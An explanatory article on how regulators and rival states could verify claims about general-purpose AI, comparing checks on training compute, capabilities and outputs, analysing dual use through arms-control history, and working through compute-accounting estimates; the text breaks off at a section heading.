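# What to Inspect When Verifying General-Purpose AI: Training Inputs, Capabilities or Outputs

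## What does it mean to verify a claim about a general-purpose AI system?

General-purpose AI systems can do a wide range of tasks, including many their developers did not plan for. The same system may draft a contract, write software, explain a chemistry problem and operate a web browser. Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build these systems, and researchers have drafted agreements under which rival states would jointly limit the systems. Under either kind of rule, a developer may report that it kept a model below a certain size, tested it for dangers before release, or blocked certain uses, and the regulator or rival state needs a way to find out whether the report is true.

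Verification means establishing whether a party's claim about its AI activity is true without having to trust that party. Definitions differ slightly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, counts anything that gives one party justified confidence that another keeps the rules, including measures that prevent violations as well as those that detect them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, adds that each side's most important secrets should stay secret, which makes verification much harder.

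Evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. A developer can learn a great deal by evaluating its own model honestly, but an outsider who receives the score has only another claim. The outsider does not know whether the developer tested the model it later released, or whether it ran the test several times and reported only the most favorable result. Monitoring is observation over time, for instance of the requests that reach a system in use. It matters because a developer can retrain a model soon after an inspection, and the inspector's findings may then no longer apply to the model in use. Verification may draw on both evaluation and monitoring, but it also gives outsiders a reason to believe the result without relying on the developer's word.

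*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into parts that can fail separately. The party under inspection, called the Prover, declares what it did with its chips. The party that checks it, called the Verifier, then has to establish three things: that the declaration is accurate, that the declared activity complies with the rule, and that nothing is missing. The second check is needed because a developer may openly declare forbidden training data and hope that nobody notices. The third covers both undeclared uses of declared chips and whole undeclared data centres. A Prover who wants to cheat will choose the part where discovery is least likely, so strong checks on declared activity provide little assurance if a second data centre can stay hidden.

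### From chips to effects

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing an AI system, from data collection to monitoring after release. Developers need chips, data and code. They gather text, images and other examples, then train a network of simple processing units on them, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. When the network makes mistakes during training, the code adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights, which are stored as a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

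Post-training is further training after the first large run. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the training code rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is using the finished model to produce outputs. Many recent systems write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and their answers improve when they use more computing power during inference.

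All these stages use computing power, or compute. Developers and regulators count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days of continuous use.

Training produces a model with certain capabilities, meaning the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them under given conditions. The developer then builds a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Outputs are the answers, code and actions that the system produces in use. Filters and other safeguards limit what users can get from a model, so one with dangerous capabilities may produce harmless outputs until somebody removes the safeguards,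 which is easier when the developer has published the weights. Outputs can in turn affect the world, for example by helping a student pass an exam or a criminal break into a hospital's network.

An inspector can examine this chain at three points: the training inputs, the capabilities of the finished model, and the outputs of the system in use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) divides the technical work in much the same way, with separate verification problems for data, compute, models and deployment. Effects are a poor target for inspection because they come too late for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, and their causes are hard to trace. For example, criminals are known to use AI in cyberattacks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds AI's overall effect on the number of attacks uncertain, since better detection could also explain the rise.

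Being near the computer is also not enough to verify a claim. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Two questions for every object

An inspector can examine a system's training inputs, capabilities or outputs, and each raises two questions: whether the inspector can establish a fact that the other party is trying to hide, and whether that fact bears on the risk the rule addresses. Baker and colleagues treat these questions separately. A Verifier might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model scores below Y on a test. It would still take a separate analysis to show that staying below X or Y reduces the danger, because compute and test scores are only proxies for it.

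How hard it is to establish a fact depends on who is hiding it. Scher distinguishes covert state projects with secret data centres, established companies that are generally law-abiding, and ideologically motivated researchers with few resources. An inspector already knows whom to inspect when the developer is an established company, but must first discover that a covert project exists.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, many properties of the most capable models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, because nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably. The Board considers it possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides it between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its own safety-testing procedures. Inspectors could establish these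 facts through human audits, software records that are difficult to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of what it has done, and protection for whistleblowers.

Compute gets most of the Board's attention. The most capable models need a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large installations are easy to spot. Inspectors can count chips and operations, and governments can withhold chips in a way they can't withhold ideas. Chip manufacturing is also concentrated, with TSMC producing about 90% of the most advanced chips.

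Nearly all of these points concern whether inspectors can find, count and control the object. Only the first bears on risk, and it shows only that the strongest models at a given time need large training runs, not that a model below some compute threshold is safe. Experts also disagree about feasibility. The Board's collected estimates for hardware checks usable between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

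So an object can be easy to check and still reveal little about risk, or the reverse. The number of chips in a declared data centre is among the easier facts to check, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a model trained there is capable in virology. What a malicious novice could achieve with the model's help is very nearly the risk itself, but no inspector can observe it before release.

### One aim, three rules

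Suppose a policy aims to stop developers from releasing any model that materially helps a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out such help. An inspector cannot check the policy's aim directly, because "materially helps" compares what a novice does with the model against what the same novice would have done without it. The rule's drafters must therefore replace the aim with something observable, and training inputs, capabilities and outputs each offer a candidate. The thresholds here are illustrative.

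| Object | The aim as a rule | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | No developer trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. | The operations that went into the model, post-training included, and grounds for believing that the developer used no other chips |
| Capabilities | No developer releases a model that outscores the average virologist on a set test of laboratory troubleshooting. | The model's best performance on questions absent from its training data, and proof that the released weights are the tested ones |
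| Outputs | No system in use gives instructions for making a listed pathogen. | The answers that real users receive, or answers to the inspector's own questions with proof that other users would get the same |

The compute cap goes further than existing law, under which passing a compute threshold triggers duties but does not make the training illegal. To verify compliance, an inspector has to show that no training run exceeded the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) observes that an agreement with such a threshold has to account for all compute above it, wherever it is. Even a perfect count would not make the cap a reliable limit on dangerous capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. A developer could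 then stay at a hundredth of the cap and make up the difference with more compute at inference. The cap would also forbid a very large model even if its developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.

A ceiling on a test score comes closer to the aim, but how much closer is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, so the ceiling in the table would have blocked that model. Models clearly help novices with computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

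The result in the laboratory was different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through procedures that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of procedures, compared with five of the 76 without.

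Nine successes in total are too few to settle the question. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial also tested models that are now dated. It does undermine the assumption that a model with a high score makes a novice dangerous, and a rule with a score ceiling depends on that assumption. Even this kind of trial measures success on a stand-in for weapons work, because an experiment on a real weapon could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

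The output ban covers what the system produces. An inspector could open an ordinary account and ask forbidden questions, but Baker and colleagues see several weaknesses in this method. It misses deployments that are not public, and a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector from the prompts or the internet address and arrange special answers. Users can also break a forbidden request into smaller steps so that no single answer violates the rule. Finally, the same answer may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. The severity of this dual-use problem depends on how easily an observer can tell the uses apart (distinguishability) and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces (integration).

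### Missed violations and false accusations

Under any of these rules, the inspector works with samples, estimates and partial access, and can miss a violation or accuse a party that complied. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed values in 1977 for the probability of detecting a diversion of nuclear material and the probability of a false alarm, as well as for the quantity of material that matters and the time allowed for detection. The group offered these values as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

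With a given set of instruments, an inspector can miss fewer violations only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. If two of a hundred sites cheat, and a check catches 95% of cheating sites but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, it will flag about two cheating sites and five honest ones, so a flagged site is more likely to be honest than cheating.

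A regulator overseeing a company can tolerate those odds. A flag starts an inquiry in which the regulator can demand documents and question staff, and a court can correct a mistake. Missed violations are also tolerable if penalties are high, because a firm that expects a one-in-three chance of being caught and a fine of ten times its gain has good reason to comply. This reasoning works better for harms that a fine can deter or repair than for a published model that helps someone make a weapon.

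A state cannot take a rival to a court with authority over both. Baker and colleagues list its possible responses to a violation, which include abandoning its own compliance, sanctions, export controls and cyber or physical attack. A false accusation could so destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. A missed violation could let the rival gain a lead while the honest state held back, and no later fine would make up for it. States therefore have reason to want lower rates of both errors than a regulator would accept, which requires better instruments or deeper access. They may also hesitate to accuse at all. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state. Scher notes that none has ever used it, though fear of a false accusation is only one possible explanation.

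Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response to an ambiguous finding. A Verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to use of the chips in question, and only later impose partial penalties. This gives an honest party several chances to clear itself. Refusal to cooperate is also evidence, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where it can support a presumption of violation.

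## Why does dual use make inspection harder?

An inspector can observe an activity accurately and still not know whether it breaks a rule. Suppose an agreement forbids states to train AI models for military logistics, and an inspector confirms that a data centre trained a model on maps, weather reports and delivery records. The model could plan routes for a supermarket's lorries or for an army's ammunition trucks. Further measurements of the chips would not help the inspector decide whether the training was allowed, because that depends on what the owner intends to do with the model.

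Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit some technologies and failed to limit others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute part of the difference to two properties of the technology, distinguishability and integration.

### Detection and disclosure

States negotiating an arms agreement need enough information to detect cheating, but they also worry that what inspectors learn about one weapon or factory could help a rival attack others. They need more information when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that information can do more damage when the technology is integrated across a state's military and civilian economy.

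Vaynman and Volpe rate distinguishability by a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how long it takes to convert a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship has armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, so a foreign intelligence service can identify a battleship under construction. Disease agents are microscopic, and some also have peaceful uses. A state can therefore prepare biological weapons in a plant that looks like an ordinary laboratory, and its rivals will need better intelligence or deeper access to find out.

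Integration depends on how many tasks a technology performs and how cheap it is to adopt. Drones are highly integrated, so an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check a limit on armed drones may also learn about weak points in other military drones, factories the state would rely on in wartime, and the design of valuable commercial products. Nuclear technology is important but has low integration, because it does few things and states keep it apart from other activities. So an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

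States can still reach an agreement when a technology has only one of these problems. If its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but it is narrowly used, they can accept intrusive inspections. If it is widely used but those uses are easy to tell apart, they can monitor it from a distance. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where deep inspections are needed but also dangerous.

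They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms in the modern era. Some changed character over time and count as more than one episode, which brings the total to 29 episodes.

| Technology | Predicted prospects | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrowly used | Best: few obstacles from the technology itself | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on weapons in orbit in 1967 |
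| Hard to distinguish, narrowly used | Modest: a narrow agreement with intrusive inspections | 6 | Inspection systems for nuclear and chemical technology; no agreement on early long-range rockets |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | Modest: national intelligence or restricted inspections | 16 | Limits on warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and other conventional arms |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | Worst: the dead zone | 5 | No agreement on drones or cyber weapons; a biological weapons treaty without a verification system |

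Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and they show how the two problems combine. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify that the Shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites supported ordinary military forces and much of the economy. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

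The overall pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 29 episodes suggests. Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, and only seven episodes fall in the two categories where the predictions are sharpest. In several others, such as the controls that victors imposed on defeated states, they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of technology from that of power. They also claim only that technology has this effect when other things are equal, so an agreement can still fail because one side expects to win the arms race.

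### Rockets before and after 1970

In the early space age, the same rockets carried satellites and warheads. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a modified intercontinental missile, and the United States put its first astronauts into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate reported that the main Soviet space facilities had been identified, but that the space and military programmes shared boosters and launch sites. American intelligence could therefore find the facilities but could not separate their space and military uses.

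In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The freeze would not have limited rockets for space exploration, so a state could have stockpiled space boosters and later converted them into missiles. The American plan tried to close this gap mainly by establishing what each rocket was for. It required each side to declare its booster factories, announce its production plans, explain the use of each space booster, and let observers examine the vehicle before every launch.

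The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. It also expected to catch up with the United States soon and had little wish to freeze its disadvantage. American officials had private doubts too, because inspections of the vehicles that carry warheads back into the atmosphere might have revealed sensitive details of American designs.

By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become less alike. Space launchers grew larger, still used liquid fuel, and stood for days on open pads at well-known sites. Missiles increasingly used solid fuel and went into hardened silos, and later onto mobile launchers, so that they could survive an attack and fire at short notice. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, using their own satellites to check compliance.

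The superpowers had also moved closer to parity, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both, and satellite cameras had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these changes made an agreement more attractive and easier to monitor. Their evidence for a separate effect is a 1971 intelligence estimate in which analysts based their confidence on visible differences between Soviet missiles and launchers rather than on better cameras. This makes it plausible that the divergence removed one obstacle, though a single case cannot show that the agreements would have failed without it.

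Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart because engineers and generals made different choices for different missions, while the physics stayed much the same. Other choices could reverse this. Iran, for example, has tested solid-fuel rockets for both satellites and missiles and has launched a satellite from a mobile launcher. Space technology as a whole moved in the opposite direction, from easy to distinguish in the 1960s to hard in the 1970s. A technology's place in the table can therefore change within a decade without anyone intending it.

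### How far the theory reaches AI

Vaynman and Volpe studied only technologies that can themselves serve as a weapon or carry one. This excludes components, technologies that enable or improve other weapons, support systems such as communications, and means of production. In a quick rating of excluded examples, they placed semiconductors, high-performance computers, electricity and the internal combustion engine in the dead zone.

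The exclusion was reasonable because states had never seriously considered limiting these technologies by treaty, since they gained far more from using them than from mutual restraint. Counting every such non-agreement as support for the theory would have exaggerated the effect of dual use. The exclusion also means that the 29 episodes do not directly test a limit on AI chips or general-purpose models, because they concern armaments and a data centre is closer to a means of production.

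The appendix briefly mentions a closer parallel. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check that German industry was not making forbidden arms, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war material, and they found this hard in practice. One firm disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors had to make repeated, unannounced visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

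In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from the outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. States will refuse this access, because AI is spreading through so many weapons and industries that even limited information about one could expose others. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on behaviour instead, which inspectors could check by watching the effects of what states do. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

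Their pessimism applies only to an agreement that limits military uses of AI and leaves civilian ones free, so that compliance depends on purpose. They do not consider a limit on all large AI systems, whatever their use. They also exclude semiconductors because states gained little from restraint, but that reason may be weaker for AI if governments come to believe that an unrestrained race endangers them all.

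### Where civilian and military AI look alike

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) takes the theory further into AI by applying it to foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology. Hickey, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, accepts that these models are highly integrated but argues that their distinguishability varies across stages of development and use.

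| Object | Distinguishability in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Low | The data for the first large training run is broad; the smaller sets used in fine-tuning reveal more about purpose. |
| Algorithms | Very low | The principles are common knowledge, the details are secret, and a model's weights fit in files that are easy to move. |
| Compute | Low to medium | The same chips serve many industries, but large installations are traceable and battlefield systems may use different chips. |
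| Capabilities | Falling as models become more general and more expert | Skill in long-term planning helps a company and a general staff alike. |
| System: hardware | High | Weapons have specialised forms, and outsiders can watch how armies test and deploy them. |
| System: software | Medium | Whether a program is civilian or military depends on its user. |
| Deployment | Higher if military versions are specialised, lower if civilian advances carry over | A drone needs fast processing on board, while an office assistant can run in a distant data centre. |

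Hickey expresses the last point as a ratio. If improving civilian models by *x* per cent improves military capability by *y* per cent, a *y/x* close to 1 means that civilian progress is also military progress, and the two become hard to tell apart. He judged the ratio low in 2024, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armed forces had barely begun to use them.

His rating for compute rests on two kinds of reasons, some of which are now out of date. The first kind concerns finding and counting chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. An inspector can't tell from these facts whether the chips serve a bank or an army. Only one reason concerns purpose. He expects military systems to use mostly older chips, because durability and reliability matter more than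 speed in the field, but he allows that intelligence analysis and weapons research could run on the same chips as civilian work.

That exception now looks important. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships in which defence contractors and leading AI companies build military applications on the most capable general models. It also describes an American command programme that uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. This is a kind of office work and doesn't need a rugged chip on a battlefield. These examples don't measure how much the military uses general models, so they can't give a new value for *y/x*, but they suggest that the ratio is rising.

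Hickey also relied on AI companies' usage policies to prevent some militaries from using their models, and noted that all the leading developers were American. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, in a 2023 article that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, had already called China the only other AI superpower, so American companies' policies would not cover every state that mattered. These policies also do not bind a user who has downloaded a model's published weights.

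His prediction about capabilities has held up better. In 2024 he thought that models probably lacked the knowledge to help significantly with biological and chemical weapons, and that this would change as they improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that, a year later, several developers could no longer rule out such help.

His high rating for hardware still stands, but it applies to the weapon, not the model. An inspector can recognise a missile launcher without knowing which model guides it, and operators can change the software after the inspector leaves. The rating supports his preference for limits on weapons platforms, which would let states restrain particular armaments while keeping the economic benefits of general models. It is little help with a rule about the models themselves.

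His ranking therefore still holds at both ends, with weapons hardware the easiest to classify as military or civilian and algorithms the hardest. Compute has probably become harder to classify and moved closer to data. This is awkward for inspectors because the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers compute among the most practical things to verify. Inspectors may learn how many chips a rival has without knowing what proportion its army uses.

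### Rules that do not depend on purpose

The difficulty so far comes from rules that forbid a purpose. A rule can instead limit a quantity or a capability for everyone. If no one may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, an inspector who finds a larger training run has found a violation, whether the model was meant for weather forecasts or for targeting. If no one may release a model that exceeds a certain score in virology, the developer's intentions don't matter. The inspector still has to establish the number of operations or the score, which may be hard, but does not have to determine what the developer intended.

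The missile freeze could in principle have worked this way, by capping the total number of large boosters, whatever they carried. Inspectors would only have had to count rockets, not classify them. But every satellite launcher would have counted against a state's missile allowance, at a time when both superpowers were racing to the Moon. The Soviet demand to ban the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon raised the same problem, and the United States refused because it would have lost a civilian programme.

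Some historical evidence supports simple, general rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and concludes that complete bans usually last longer than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. States largely kept to bans on blinding lasers and exploding bullets. Early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack only some targets collapsed in wartime. A complete ban sets a clear line, which leaves each side less room to excuse violations.

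The parallel with a compute cap is imperfect. The rules on submarines and bombers failed under the pressure of combat, and inspectors had no trouble recognising a submarine. Scharre and Lamberth also doubt that a general ban on AI could be as clear as a ban on gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. A limit in FLOP avoids that dispute, because operations can be counted without settling what counts as AI. But they also find that rules made in advance for a new technology work better when they refer to a weapon's intended effect rather than to technical details, because the details change. A compute threshold is a technical detail, and developers will make it obsolete as they learn to get more from each operation.

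A rule about intent is likely to stay relevant, but it is hard for inspectors to check compliance with it. They can check a numerical limit more easily, but the limit goes out of date. An agreement could reduce this problem by allowing the parties to revise the limit, but they would have to renegotiate as the technology changed, and each revision would give a state that had gained an advantage a chance to protect it.

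The larger drawback of a general limit is that it also restricts permitted uses. Hickey calls compute regulation a coarse tool because it often reduces civilian and military capacity together. A compute cap would hold back a model for drug discovery along with one for war planning. The drawback is greater when the thing being restricted has more legitimate uses. A limit on skill at virology would deprive many researchers of a useful assistant. A ban on models that can copy themselves without human help, which Hickey gives as an example of a possible red line, would probably restrict much less legitimate use, because few customers want such a model.

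Governments will want exemptions so that a compute cap restricts fewer beneficial uses, but exemptions can force inspectors to judge purpose again. If hospitals may exceed the cap, an inspector has to decide whether a training run was really for a hospital. Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting compute only for military AI, to spare civilian innovation. They suspect that compute is a better guide to danger in military systems than in general ones, and they call for research to test this. Even if they are right, inspectors would need to know which training runs are military, and a state that wished to cheat would label its runs civilian. An exemption is easier to verify when it depends on something inspectors can observe. For example, a rule could allow larger training runs only at listed sites that accept closer inspection, whoever owns them.

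A general limit also leaves the disclosure problem unsolved and may make it worse. Inspectors who must account for all large training runs have to examine commercial, scientific and military data centres, all of which hold secrets unrelated to the agreement. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, such a limit moves AI out of the dead zone by making violations easy to distinguish, but AI remains as widely integrated as before. For weapons that were also easy to distinguish but widely integrated, states relied on their own intelligence or accepted tightly restricted inspections. A central question for any such agreement is therefore whether technical methods can let inspectors check a number while learning nothing else.

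Dual use is a smaller obstacle to regulating companies within one country than to verifying an agreement between states, except where the company also works for the armed forces. A regulator also faces the detection problem, since a company's model may serve both permitted and forbidden ends. But the regulator is not a military rival of the company, and the law can require its staff to keep trade secrets and punish those who disclose them. Governments already inspect chemical plants and license explosives on these terms.

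### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to make or keep toxic chemicals as weapons, but lets them use the same substances in industry. Its inspectors examine chemicals and equipment, whose purpose is as hard to see as it is in AI. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless liquids, and a plant that makes pesticides or plastics may have much of the equipment needed to make weapons.

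Under the convention, states declare their stocks and production plants, and annexes sort chemicals into three groups by how useful they are for peaceful purposes. This means inspectors do not have to judge the purpose of the whole chemical industry. The first group contains warfare agents such as sarin and mustard agent, together with their immediate precursors, and has very little commercial use. The second contains chemicals with legitimate uses in small quantities, and the third contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. An undeclared stock of a first-group chemical is therefore strong evidence of a violation. For the third group, an inspector needs more context, such as whether the amounts match the plant's declared business.

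States took a long time to accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiations began in 1980, but the Soviet Union agreed to mandatory inspections only in 1987. Inspections would open thousands of plants to foreigners, and both armies and companies had secrets to protect. The convention lets inspectors enter any site but allows the host to lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped write the procedures. The convention came into force in 1997, and nearly every state has joined.

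The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a purpose, but it has no standing inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe report that the negotiators deliberately left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory. The United States considered biological weapons of little military value, had already decided to give up its own, and saw little reason for others to cheat. The Soviet Union valued them more and built a large secret programme in violation of the treaty. Later attempts to add verification failed in 2002. By then, equipment suitable for both medicine and weapons had spread to almost every country.

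Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological technology the same ratings: hard to distinguish, narrowly used by the military, and widely used in the economy. Those ratings therefore cannot explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not, so they look to differences between the industries. By the 1990s, chemical manufacturing was mature, had relatively few secrets worth stealing, and was accustomed to government inspection at home. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries, had much to lose, and strongly opposed inspections. This explanation is reasonable, but it was made after the outcomes were known. It suggests that an industry's secrecy and habits matter, as well as how many places use its products.

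On that measure, AI companies resemble biotechnology companies more than chemical ones, because they compete through recent discoveries and guard the details. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the failure to verify the biological treaty to the variety of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and dual use. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and passes through complicated supply chains.

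Chips give AI inspectors one advantage over biological inspectors, because a data centre, unlike a microbe, cannot multiply from a tiny sample. Advanced chips come from few factories, which makes them more like the products of a declared chemical plant. But no AI chip is comparable to sarin, which has almost no innocent explanation when an inspector finds it. Every advanced chip belongs with the bulk chemicals in the third group, so a chip count is evidence of a violation only if the rule limits the number of chips.

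## Can an inspector establish how much compute went into training?

Under a cap on training compute, inspectors need not judge a developer's purpose, but they must still count operations that nobody can see. The finished model is little help, because its weights contain no record of how many operations produced them. Inspectors have to rely on evidence from the hardware instead. Each chip has a serial number and needs roughly a kilowatt of power. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city.

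TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips and dominates the process that joins them to fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that no other firm can yet do this at TSMC's scale, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory. An inspector who watches a few factories can therefore see nearly every new advanced chip before it reaches its buyer.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

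One estimate of training compute multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of that top speed used for training. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer reports 40% utilisation. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the estimate is:

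20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is well below a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The inspector can count the chips and perhaps confirm the dates, but so far must rely on the developer's own figure for utilisation.

| Utilisation | Training compute | Within a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
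| 50% | 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 64% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | At the limit |
| 100% | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No |

Large training runs commonly achieve 30% to 50% utilisation, so the developer has probably complied. But to rule out a breach, the inspector would need more than the chip count and the dates: evidence that these chips could not have reached 64% utilisation on this job. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation among the unsolved problems of verification. For a 90-day run, a chip count alone can rule out a breach only if there are fewer than about 12,860 chips, because that number could not reach the cap even at full utilisation.

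Chip speed also depends on how the numbers are stored. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, the theoretical maximum in the table doubles to 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A cap therefore needs to specify which operations count.

The other estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard dense model uses every parameter (roughly, every weight) to process every token. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model on the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *Does Distributed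 Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calls this the standard formula. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20.7 trillion training tokens would need about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as the run above.

The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it leaves out the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. It also depends on the developer's declarations, because an inspector with access to the weights can count the parameters but can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used.

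The two estimates are more useful together. Suppose the developer had declared only 10 trillion tokens for the same model and the same chips. The formula then gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which implies a utilisation of only 19%. The developer may have run its chips badly, or it may have used them half the time for something it did not declare. The discrepancy proves neither, but it gives the inspector a reason to ask how the chips were used.

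### Accounting for the chips' time

So far the inspector has examined one run that the developer chose to declare. To check for undeclared work on known chips, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the Verifier checks that declared jobs use up nearly all the chip time. They prefer tracking compute because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to trace.

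In 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days. If the inspector can confirm how the developer used 1.6 million of them, 200,000 are unaccounted for. Even at full utilisation, those could supply only 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, far too little to break the cap on their own. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same reasoning, in which the data centre shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this argument non-trivial because the inspector also needs to know how long each declared job should have taken. Otherwise, a developer could hide work by overstating how long a permitted job took.

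Small errors also matter more as the number of chips grows. If a country has a million such chips and its inspectors can account for 95% of their time over a year, about 18 million chip-days are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for six training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Compute accounting that is convincing for one data centre can therefore be weak for a large country, even with equally accurate instruments.

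### Shavit's proposal and what has changed

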